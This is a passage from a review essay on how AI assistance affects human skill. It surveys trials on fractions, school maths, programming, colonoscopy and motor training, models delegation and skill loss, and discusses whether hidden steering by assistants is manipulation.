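The marking counted skipped problems as wrong, so roughly half of the 6-point gap came from people not trying and half from wrong answers. A user who skipped a problem might still have an undamaged internal model. Someone used to instant answers may still know how to divide fractions but not feel like doing it for a flat fee.

The third experiment used passages from practice materials for the SAT, the American college admission test. People had to work out how the author of one short text would respond to another. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. Exclusions were again slightly uneven, but the gap in solved questions was still 11 points after the researchers dropped the two weakest people from the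 AI group to make the groups equal.

### Who asked for answers

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly got answers from it solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent solved by people without AI. Since the opening test, the scores of those who sought answers had fallen by 11 percentage points, while the scores of those who sought hints had risen by 5.

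People chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that asking for answers caused the harm or that asking for hints prevented it. Someone who asks only for answers may already care less about the task. The groups scored similarly on the opening test, which is some reassurance, but those problems were easy and came before anyone was tired or bored.

The best evidence that self-selection affected the results comes from the remaining 12 per cent of the AI group, 37 people who said they had not used the chatbot at all. They had therefore practised in much the same way as the people without AI, but they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than that group. Unless that was luck, people who ignore an available chatbot are better at fractions, or keener, than average. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have done worse partly because they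 were weaker at fractions or less keen to begin with.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. They also tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so their results don't show whether the loss fades by the next day or builds up over months.

### An open chatbot and a guarded one

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school two kinds of AI tutor, both built on GPT-4. The practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, whereas participants in the fractions study had no reason to do well. The researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial in detail.

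About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. A teacher first reviewed a topic. Students then practised with their books and notes, with an open chatbot called GPT Base, or with a guarded one called GPT Tutor. Afterwards, they all took a closed-book exam in which every question closely matched a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to each kind of practice, but the school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random.

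GPT Base had instructions to help the student solve the problem, and generally gave the solution if asked. GPT Tutor had instructions never to give the full solution. It first had students show their work, then gave them only as much information as they needed to continue. It also had the correct solution and a list of mistakes the school's teachers expected. For example, if a student said the slope of the line 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 was 2, GPT Tutor was supposed to point out that the equation wasn't in the form that shows the slope directly.

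| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

These scores are the average with books and notes, adjusted by each tutor's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not change exam scores.

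Accounts of this trial usually present the result for GPT Tutor as good news, because the guardrails removed the harm. The result is also disappointing for anyone who wants assistants to teach. GPT Tutor withheld answers, asked for reasoning and responded to common mistakes, but its students still learned no more than students with a textbook. The estimate is precise enough that a gain of more than about two points on the exam is unlikely. Students with GPT Tutor nevertheless thought they had done significantly better on the exam, and those with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

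Bastani and colleagues considered two ways in which GPT Base could have done harm. It might have taught students false methods, since it got the practice problems right only 51 per cent of the time. Or students might have copied its answers without thinking. Two findings point to copying:

- When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem, but not significantly worse on the matching exam question. Had they been learning its methods, the mistakes should have carried over.
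- Its slips in arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High school students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic.

The students' messages are consistent with this. Students using GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those using GPT Tutor increasingly offered their own attempts. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but greater accuracy wouldn't stop students from copying answers and might encourage it.

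However, GPT Tutor both withheld the answers and had correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

### Learning a programming library

Adults at work often have to learn and produce at the same time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

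The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). That is about 15 per cent of the available marks, although the paper reports 17 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All 26 people in the AI group finished the second program, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors while working and fixed them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill people most need when they supervise an AI that writes code.

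Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent. Four others who kept asking it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two people let the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86 per cent.

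Those last two worked almost exactly like the four who delegated everything, except that they asked questions at the end. If the pattern held in a larger group, it would suggest that someone can take the answer first and learn from it afterwards. But two people are too few to establish that, and these programmers, like the fraction solvers, chose their own way of working. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, participants knew that a quiz was coming, so those who wanted to do well on it had a reason to ask more.

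The main comparison is randomised, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The loss was 0.74 standard deviations here, compared with 0.20 in the better fractions experiment and about 0.19 for GPT Base in the Turkish school. Those two large trials agree closely, and small trials that detect an effect tend to overestimate it. The study's 20-person pilot had shown a loss of 1.7. The larger loss could still be real, because everything about Trio was new to these programmers and they had more to miss.

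The pilots also showed how hard it is to stop people using AI in online experiments. In the first, 35 per cent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did. A stricter warning in the second only reduced this to about 25 per cent. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools, so some of the people they scored as "unaided" may have had help.

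### Paying for each answer

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how often people asked for help by charging points for it. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, two groups could ask an AI for the position of one random object, at 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each point was worth a small bonus. A third group had no AI. Everyone worked alone before and after that period.

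People asked for help 6.67 times on average at the low price and 3.33 times at the high one. Skill, measured as the number of correctly placed objects per minute, rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 at the high price and by 1.32 at the low price. This is the order one would expect if cheap answers hinder learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the low price and no AI is significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10), and final accuracy was the same in all three groups. The low-price group was only slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI.

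Assisted work can be a misleading measure of a user's skill. When the researchers predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle phase, they overestimated those who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't. An assistant that withdraws help when the user seems to be doing well could therefore withdraw it too early, because the user's performance partly reflects that help.

### One kind of teaching against another

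Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard compared AI with a good teacher in an introductory physics course, which none of the trials described so far did. The University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* points out that they compared it with active learning, in which students work on problems together and get feedback, rather than with lectures, which would have been easier to beat. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that the course was already very well taught (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024).

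Students learned more working alone at home with the AI tutor than they did in class. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that the tutor encouraged students to think and try a problem before it showed the answer. Students at home worked through the same activities as the class, and Kestin supplied the tutor with the feedback he had planned to give in person.

The trial is good evidence that AI can teach, and it sets a higher standard than GPT Tutor met. But the tutor and the class differed in several ways besides the AI. For example, students using the tutor worked at home and at their own pace. Both groups were also being taught, so the trial didn't test the effects of receiving answers or being steered. The Harvard researchers recommend such a tutor mainly for introducing difficult material, with class time used for more advanced work.

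The evidence from surgical training is similar but weaker. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials with medical students. In one, with 70 students, performance scores were better with an AI tutor than with a human one. Another, with 124 students, found no significant difference. A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combines four studies with 268 people and finds a small advantage for AI in experts' ratings, but rates the evidence as low-certainty.

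### Explanations without an answer

The cart assistant can say "push 3, because each unit moves the cart two metres", but the user may take the 3 and ignore the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with nutrition decisions and a simulated AI. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions at the time but learned nothing, even when they had to make their own choice first. In a separate experiment, people saw only the explanation and had to work out the decision from it. They also made better decisions at the time, and they did learn.

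In the cart example, the equivalent would be to say only "each unit moves the cart two metres", so that the user has to work out the push from the new number. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding from a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues, in which the effects of the AI's help depended on whether it told players what to do or directed their attention.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that still recommends an answer, but also predicts what the person would probably choose and explains why its recommendation is different. For the cart, it might say, "You would probably push 6, which would be right if each unit moved the cart one metre. Each unit moves it two, so push 3." People who got these explanations later made better decisions alone than people whose explanations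 only justified the AI's choice. Their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

Of the trials here, this one comes closest to testing whether an assistant should address a misconception. It supports doing so and suggests that the right explanation can offset some of the harm of giving the answer. But both groups received explanations, so neither was simply steered.

### When AI-written examples help

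Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Not Cheating*, found the opposite of what the fractions study would suggest. People practised writing cover letters, either alone or with an AI tool that could improve their drafts. Those with the tool put in less effort during practice but wrote better letters afterwards without it. In a further experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written letter did about as well as those who used the tool, so the learning seems to have come from seeing examples.

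*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a similar result in mathematics. In a trial with 274 people across four subject areas, help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for people who had no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

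These results show that AI can do the work in front of someone and leave them better at it, so the other trials don't justify a general conclusion that AI assistance harms learning.

### What could reconcile the results

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that results vary substantially with the design of the interaction. The most popular explanation is that people learn only when they do the thinking themselves. Wu and colleagues found that people gained more skill if they worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help, and that the number of requests made no difference after controlling for this time. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, similarly distinguishes competitive programmers who use AI instead of practising from those who use it alongside practice. If effort explains the results, designers should try to make people think. *Designing Against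 Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback about people's own thinking made them hand less of it to an AI.

But the letter writers learned more with less effort. What they saw may matter as much as how hard they worked. A good cover letter shows the qualities that the next letter needs, such as how to open and what to leave out. Someone who types "answer?" for (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 and copies down 11/20 is no better prepared for the next problem, because the answer shows almost nothing about how to reach it. A *worked example*, which sets out every step of a solution, is more like the cover letter because it can teach the method to anyone who reads it.

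The comparison groups also differed. In the fractions study, people without AI saw the correct solution after each mistake, and the Turkish students had just had a lesson and could consult their books. They were already learning reasonably well, so an assistant that displaced this practice could make them learn less. In the mathematics trial, people without ChatGPT's hints barely improved, so almost any useful information would have put the other groups ahead.

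Prior skill may explain some of the rest. Beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling with problems, while more advanced learners no longer need the examples and learn more from practice. Education researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*. It would fit the results of the fractions study, which excluded people who couldn't do fractions at all, and of the physics tutor, which introduced new material.

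These are all parts of the assistance dilemma, the choice between helping students and holding back so that they learn, which Koedinger and Aleven (2007) set out in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*. A simple way to picture it is to multiply two probabilities, that the learner works through the material and that they understand it if they do. With made-up figures:

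| Kind of help | Works through it | Beginner understands it | Beginner learns | Advanced learner understands it | Advanced learner learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 18% | 80% | 72% |
| Answer on request | 20% | 40% | 8% | 90% | 18% |
| Worked example | 70% | 70% | 49% | 90% | 63% |

With these numbers, the beginner should study the example and the advanced learner should practise alone. Getting the answer on request is the worst choice for both, because few people go back over a problem they can already mark as finished. An assistant that insisted on an explanation before moving on would raise the first figure in the answer-on-request row, much as the two programmers did by questioning the code they had been given.

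The dilemma is more useful for describing the results than for predicting them. GPT Tutor seems to have been a sensible middle course, yet students learned no more with it than with the textbook. The right amount of help also changes as a learner improves. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* reports that personalising the order of problems raised exam scores in a course where every student had an AI tutor. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* doesn't settle the matter either, as it found no reliable difference in effects between subjects, kinds of task, AI models or lengths of study. Those categories may be too coarse, since two trials can both use ChatGPT for mathematics but differ in whether a student can get the answer by asking.

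| Trial | Design | Kind of help | Result with help | Result alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Randomised, 585 adults, fractions | Chatbot that gives answers, against none | Better | Worse (0.71 against 0.77) |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Randomised by class, school mathematics | Open chatbot, against books | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same trial | Hints and responses to common mistakes, against books | 127% better | No difference |
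| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised, 52 programmers | Coding assistant, against none | Not significantly faster | Worse by 4.15 points out of 27 |
| Wu and colleagues | Randomised, 124 adults, logic puzzles | Partial answers at two prices, against none | Varied with use | Slightly smaller gains at the low price, weak evidence |
| Kestin and colleagues | Randomised, physics students | AI tutor, against active learning in class | Higher engagement | Better |
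| Gajos and Mamykina | Randomised, nutrition decisions | Explanation without a recommendation, against none | Better | Better |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Randomised, decision task | Explanation aimed at a likely misconception, against an ordinary one | No less accurate | Better |
| Lira and colleagues | Randomised, cover letters | AI writing tool, against practice alone | Less effort | Better |

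## Human competence over months and years

Most of those trials tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, so they don't show whether a small loss from one session would build up over a year of daily use or be gone by the next morning.

Suppose each session with an assistant leaves someone's skill one point further behind where unaided practice would have put it. If half of the gap closes between sessions, it never exceeds two points. If a tenth closes, the gap grows towards ten points, and if none closes, it reaches fifty after fifty sessions.

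How much people recover depends on what they lost. In the fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, some people may have skipped problems because they had got used to quick answers, and their reluctance to work without them could wear off overnight. People who never learned a method would still need to practise it. People also change how much they rely on an assistant over time, which can speed up the loss or reverse it.

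### When habits and skill change together

Huang and Vishnoi express this feedback between skill and reliance in two equations:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) · [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ · p · s]

dp/dt = κ · p(1 − p) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − s_AI)²]

Here s is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks they delegate to an AI with skill s_AI. The left-hand sides are the rates at which s and p change. Δ sets how fast skill decays when the AI does the work, and κ sets how fast people change their habits. The average error on a task is (1 − skill)².

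In the first equation, the tasks people do themselves raise their skill, and the tasks they delegate lower it. In the second, people delegate more when their error is larger than the AI's, and less when it is smaller. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

Take someone with a skill of 0.4 who has an AI with a skill of 0.5 and starts by delegating 30 per cent of their tasks. With Δ at 2 and κ at 3, the values that Huang and Vishnoi use in their charts, the equations give this result:

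| Time | Skill with AI | Share delegated | Error with AI | Skill without AI | Error without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Long run | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The units of time are arbitrary and could stand for weeks or years.

At first the AI helps, because it makes smaller errors than the person does. The person's skill also rises, since they still do 70 per cent of the work, but more slowly than it would through practice alone. As long as their skill stays below 0.5, the AI's work looks better and they delegate more. Shortly before time 2, they begin to lose skill faster than practice builds it. In the end the AI does everything and the error settles at the AI's level of 0.25, while someone who practised alone would have stopped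 making errors.

The person using the AI has no obvious reason to stop, because their results are better at time 2 than at the start and they never see how well they would have done without it. At time 2, someone practising alone makes less than half as much error as the person using the AI.

A small difference in initial delegation can reverse the outcome. If the same person begins by delegating 20 per cent instead of 30, their skill reaches the AI's after about two units of time. From then on their own work looks better than the AI's, so they delegate less and less and end up fully skilled. Beginners are more at risk, because the less skill someone has, the less delegation it takes to put them on a path to losing it. A better AI puts more people on that path and makes the early gains last longer.

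### What the result depends on

The collapse happens because people adjust their habits to recent results. If the person in the example always delegated 30 per cent, their skill would settle at (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δ·p), which is 0.54, well short of full skill but slightly better than the AI.

Another assumption is that people learn nothing from work they delegate. The cover letter experiments by Lira and colleagues suggest that they sometimes do. Huang and Vishnoi add such learning to a second version of the model, in which studying the AI's work pulls people towards the AI's level. The losing path still exists in this version, but it ends at a higher skill level. If the pull is as strong as the decay, a person who delegates everything ends up with half of the AI's skill, here 0.25, instead of none.

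The comparison with the no-AI baseline needs the stronger assumption that practice alone eventually makes anyone perfect, while the AI never improves. Someone whose skill would level off at 0.4 with practice would always make an error of 0.36 without the AI, so an AI with an error of 0.25 would be a lasting improvement. If the AI approached perfection, the person could lose all their skill and still get excellent results for as long as they had the AI. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about tasks that people can learn to do better than their tools, and the number of such tasks is shrinking.

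The people in the model also look only at current results. Huang and Vishnoi show that it helps if they count a small penalty for each delegated task, which they might do because they value their own skill. In the example, the gap between the person's error and the AI's is 0.11 at the start, so any larger penalty would make them delegate less from the beginning.

The numbers here are only illustrations, but Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could estimate the model's parameters from records of people's work.

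### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept working both with and without it.

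In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after (p = 0.009).

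That would be an alarming loss in three months for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. But when the same doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. This system raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, both with and without it, or fewer of the later patients had them.

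The patients might have differed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. The study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel, a gap that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important.

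The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it was very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

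*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a before-and-after comparison can show a decline but not whether it comes from lost skill, reduced effort or a change in patients. It recommends introducing a tool to groups of teams in random order, so that the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and then took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more:

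| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The estimate for the experienced doctors is precise enough that a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

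Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If a doctor working without AI still half expects it to draw a box around each polyp, the problem is attention, and it could disappear once the doctor stops using AI permanently.

The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case we wouldn't expect their skill to decline.

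Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that AI does not cause lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary drop plausible and give little support for a permanent one.

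### Students over a term and longer

The evidence from education is less reassuring. According to Liu and colleagues, Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had done coursework with AI performed worse afterwards, and that the loss lasted. A delayed test rules out the explanation that students were just tired or annoyed at losing the AI.

The largest study, by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), they estimate that students who adopted AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams, with longer-run losses in entrance examinations. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern over a much shorter period with their open chatbot in Turkey. However, students in the quasi-experimental Chinese study chose whether to use AI, and something else in their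 lives may have changed at the same time.

Other studies provide weaker evidence of harm or find none. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that found a decline but had no comparison group without AI. In an experiment it describes by Karny and colleagues (2024), AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable lasting effect, positive or negative.

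The senior doctors already had the skill and kept using it on days without AI. Many of the students were learning the material for the first time, so having an AI do their homework replaced the practice that would have taught them. This difference could explain the contrast.

### Withdrawing help in stages

An assistant can try to avoid dependence by *fading*, or withdrawing its help as the user's skill grows. This mixes the two strategies over time, with more steering at the start and more independent practice at the end.

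*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared constant support with gradually reduced support for trainees learning chest compressions for resuscitation. Trainees should push 5 to 6 centimetres deep, 100 to 120 times a minute. A headset showed a coloured ring on a dummy's chest, and an air cylinder inside the dummy changed the chest's resistance to guide the trainee's hands. One group of 12 had full support in all three rounds of training. Another 12 had full support in the first round, weaker support in the second, and only brief warnings in the third.

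Everyone then took two tests without help, one right after training and one 30 days later. A score of 1 would mean every compression was on target.

| Training | Depth, straight after | Depth, 30 days later | Rate, straight after | Rate, 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant support | 0.818 | 0.730 | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Fading support | 0.785 | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.797 |

Trainees with constant support did better on the first test, while those whose support faded did better on the second. All four differences were statistically significant but small, and each group had only 12 people. Most of the trainees were medical students who knew they would have to come back.

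The reversal shows that a single-session trial, which tests people straight away, can make a method look better or worse than it will turn out to be. Both tests were unaided, yet the first favored the method that did worse in the following month.

Fading had a much larger effect in a driving simulator. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 48 people steer a race car while the computer handled the speed. Each person did 25 training runs. A third of them had no help, and a third had full assistance, in which the computer cancelled the force of their hands on the wheel and steered for them. The rest started with full assistance and lost it gradually, depending on how well they drove. All three groups also did eight unaided runs before training and eight more after training and a ten-minute break.

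| Training | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43 | 68 | 25 |
| Full assistance | 39 | 63 | 24 |
| Fading assistance | 50 | 87 | 37 |

The score, out of 100, combines speed, staying on the track and finishing the lap. With full assistance, people averaged about 95 by the end of training, but their average fell by more than 30 points when they had to steer alone. Everyone in the fading group finished every lap of the final test.

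The fading group started somewhat higher, although the difference was not statistically significant. Its last few training runs were also unaided, so its members had just practised what the test required. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group with no help had practised unaided 25 times and still did much worse. People seem to have learned a good line through the corners from the early assistance, then learned to drive it themselves in the later runs. But the test followed a break of only ten minutes, so it doesn't show how they would drive a month later.

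### The guidance hypothesis

The *guidance hypothesis*, from research on how people learn movements, could explain results like these. It holds that strong, constant guidance improves performance while it lasts, but learners come to rely on it and don't learn to notice their own mistakes. Constant help should therefore look best during training and worse once it is gone.

The resuscitation study fits this prediction well. In interviews, three quarters of the fading group said they had come to rely more on how the compressions felt, while people with constant support mostly remembered the system's cues. Dong and colleagues call this an interpretation because they didn't measure what people were attending to.

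Other results from the same experiments fit less well with the idea that guidance does harm simply by being constant. Drivers who had full assistance, with the computer steering for them throughout, improved almost exactly as much as those who taught themselves. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier driving studies in which continuous guidance improved performance.

In the resuscitation study, three other groups had constant but less helpful support, for example with the display on a television instead of on the dummy's chest. After 30 days they scored between 0.497 and 0.631 for depth, compared with 0.730 for the group with the ring and the guided resistance. So the kind of guidance seems to have mattered more than whether it faded, although the statistical tests for this comparison were less clear at 30 days than on the first day.

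These studies support a narrower version of the hypothesis. Guidance probably impairs learning when people rely on it instead of noticing their own errors, and impairs it less when it shows them what a correct action looks or feels like. This distinction is an inference from a few dozen learners of physical skills. Nobody has shown that it holds for writing or programming, where the learner can read the assistant's work afterwards.

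### The case for letting skills go

Fading is useful only if the help is going to end. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in a real emergency the rescuer needs to give good compressions immediately, so an assistant at the scene should probably give constant support. Proponents of steering extend this reasoning to most of daily life. Few office workers can calculate a square root by hand, and hardly anyone thinks they should spend a week learning how.

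The time saved also matters. *Ontological deskilling* describes the hope that automating repetitive work will free doctors for harder reasoning and for their patients. A doctor who spends an afternoon practising a task that a machine performs reliably has one less afternoon for everything else. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes another possibility, which it calls restructuring, in which doctors exchange one set of skills for another, memorising less and doing more to check and adapt what the AI produces.

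Simple arithmetic often supports this side. Suppose the cart's assistant fails on one trip in a thousand, and a user who never learned how the cart moves then misses by six metres. That adds an average of only six millimetres per trip, so almost any lesson would be a waste of time. If this user failed an unaided test, the result would show a real loss of skill, but one with almost no consequences.

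This is a strong argument, and people who warn about deskilling don't always answer it. Someone whose unaided performance falls has lost some skill, but whether that matters depends on how often they will need it and what happens if they don't have it.

### Skills worth keeping

The average is misleading when a single failure is very bad. A six-metre miss that is harmless on an empty track can be fatal at the edge of a quay. Outages can also affect everyone at once. If one doctor forgets how to find adenomas, a colleague can take over, but if a whole hospital depends on the same service, nobody can cover when it fails. Fortune (2025), reporting on the Polish study, mentions earlier evidence from aviation that professionals have relied on automation at the expense of safety.

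Unusual cases are another reason to keep a skill, because a tool can be reliable on average but poor at some kinds of case. In the Norwegian trial, 13 per cent of patients had inflammatory bowel disease, which can change how abnormal tissue looks. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the AI's training data may not have prepared it for these patients. A doctor who lets the AI find the easy polyps will have had less practice when they need to find the difficult ones without its help.

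The most common argument for keeping skills is that people need them to judge the tool's output. For example, *Beyond Time Saved* cites a prescribing study in which clinicians abandoned a correct first judgement in about 5 per cent of cases when the software gave wrong advice. But it also cites a study in which doctors using ChatGPT diagnosed no better than doctors without it, although ChatGPT alone did better than the doctors. In that study, the doctors' own judgement seems to have removed the benefit of a better tool.

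Checking helps only if the person catches more errors than they introduce. Suppose a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and its supervisor catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the supervisor corrects 25 errors and introduces about 28. As tools improve, a supervisor has to become more skilled or more selective to be useful. At some point it makes more sense to have people check only the kinds of case where they are known to do better than the tool.

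Finally, some skills are worth keeping because *other skills depend on them*. Someone who can't divide fractions will have trouble with algebra, even if they never otherwise need to divide a fraction. This reason applies mainly to learners. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling, in which an experienced doctor gradually loses a skill, from "never-skilling", in which a trainee never forms it. The experienced doctor can probably recover the skill with some practice, but the trainee never had it and may not realise that anything is missing.

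So teaching is easiest to justify for beginners, basic skills and rare but serious failures, and steering for self-contained tasks that a tool already does well. For tasks in between, an organisation can measure whether people are losing a skill before deciding whether to protect it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes that clinicians handle some cases without AI at regular intervals. Those cases have to be comparable, because people ask for more help with difficult work, and a doctor who used the AI heavily and then did badly may have had harder patients.

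## Consent: who decides whether the user is taught or steered

Organisations that decide which of their staff's skills to protect, and designers who set an assistant's patience, are choosing for people who may disagree. A commuter may resent being taught about carts, and an apprentice driver may be angry to discover that a machine has been halving their every push for a year.

### Whether hidden steering is manipulation

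The usual objection to hidden steering is that it manipulates people. The argument has three premises:

1. The assistant exploits a false belief.
2. The user can't see it doing so.
3. The user would object if they knew.

If all three premises are true, it seems fair to call the help manipulation, even if the result is good. But for some kinds of help, only some of them are true.

Only the second premise is even partly true of power steering in a car. A motor supplies much of the force that turns the wheels. Many drivers probably have no idea how hard the wheels would be to turn without it, and they can't see it working. But the help doesn't depend on their ignorance, because it works just as well for a mechanic. Hardly anyone would object to it either, since manufacturers advertise it.

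The halved push depends on a false belief, since it gives the right result only while the user is mistaken, but "exploits" may be too strong a word. A con artist uses a false belief to get something the victim doesn't want to give, while the assistant uses one to give the user what they asked for. Whether the user would object depends on what they want from the cart, so the commuter might not care but the apprentice would.

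Medical displays are harder to judge. Noti and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends a throat culture, which the doctor knows how to read, over a more precise blood test that the doctor doesn't yet understand. The doctor sees the recommendation but not the reason for it. A busy doctor might be grateful, but one who learned that the algorithm had been hiding the better test for years probably wouldn't be.

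Noti and colleagues could find no formal line between simplifying and manipulating because their model doesn't include consent. The algorithm minimises the doctor's error. In their example with three tests, omitting the test that the doctor most overrates reduces the error for a single patient by the same amount whether the doctor asked for a shorter list, knows that a test is missing, or doesn't know. A designer therefore has to add consent as a separate requirement, for instance that the doctor can always see which tests the algorithm left out and why.

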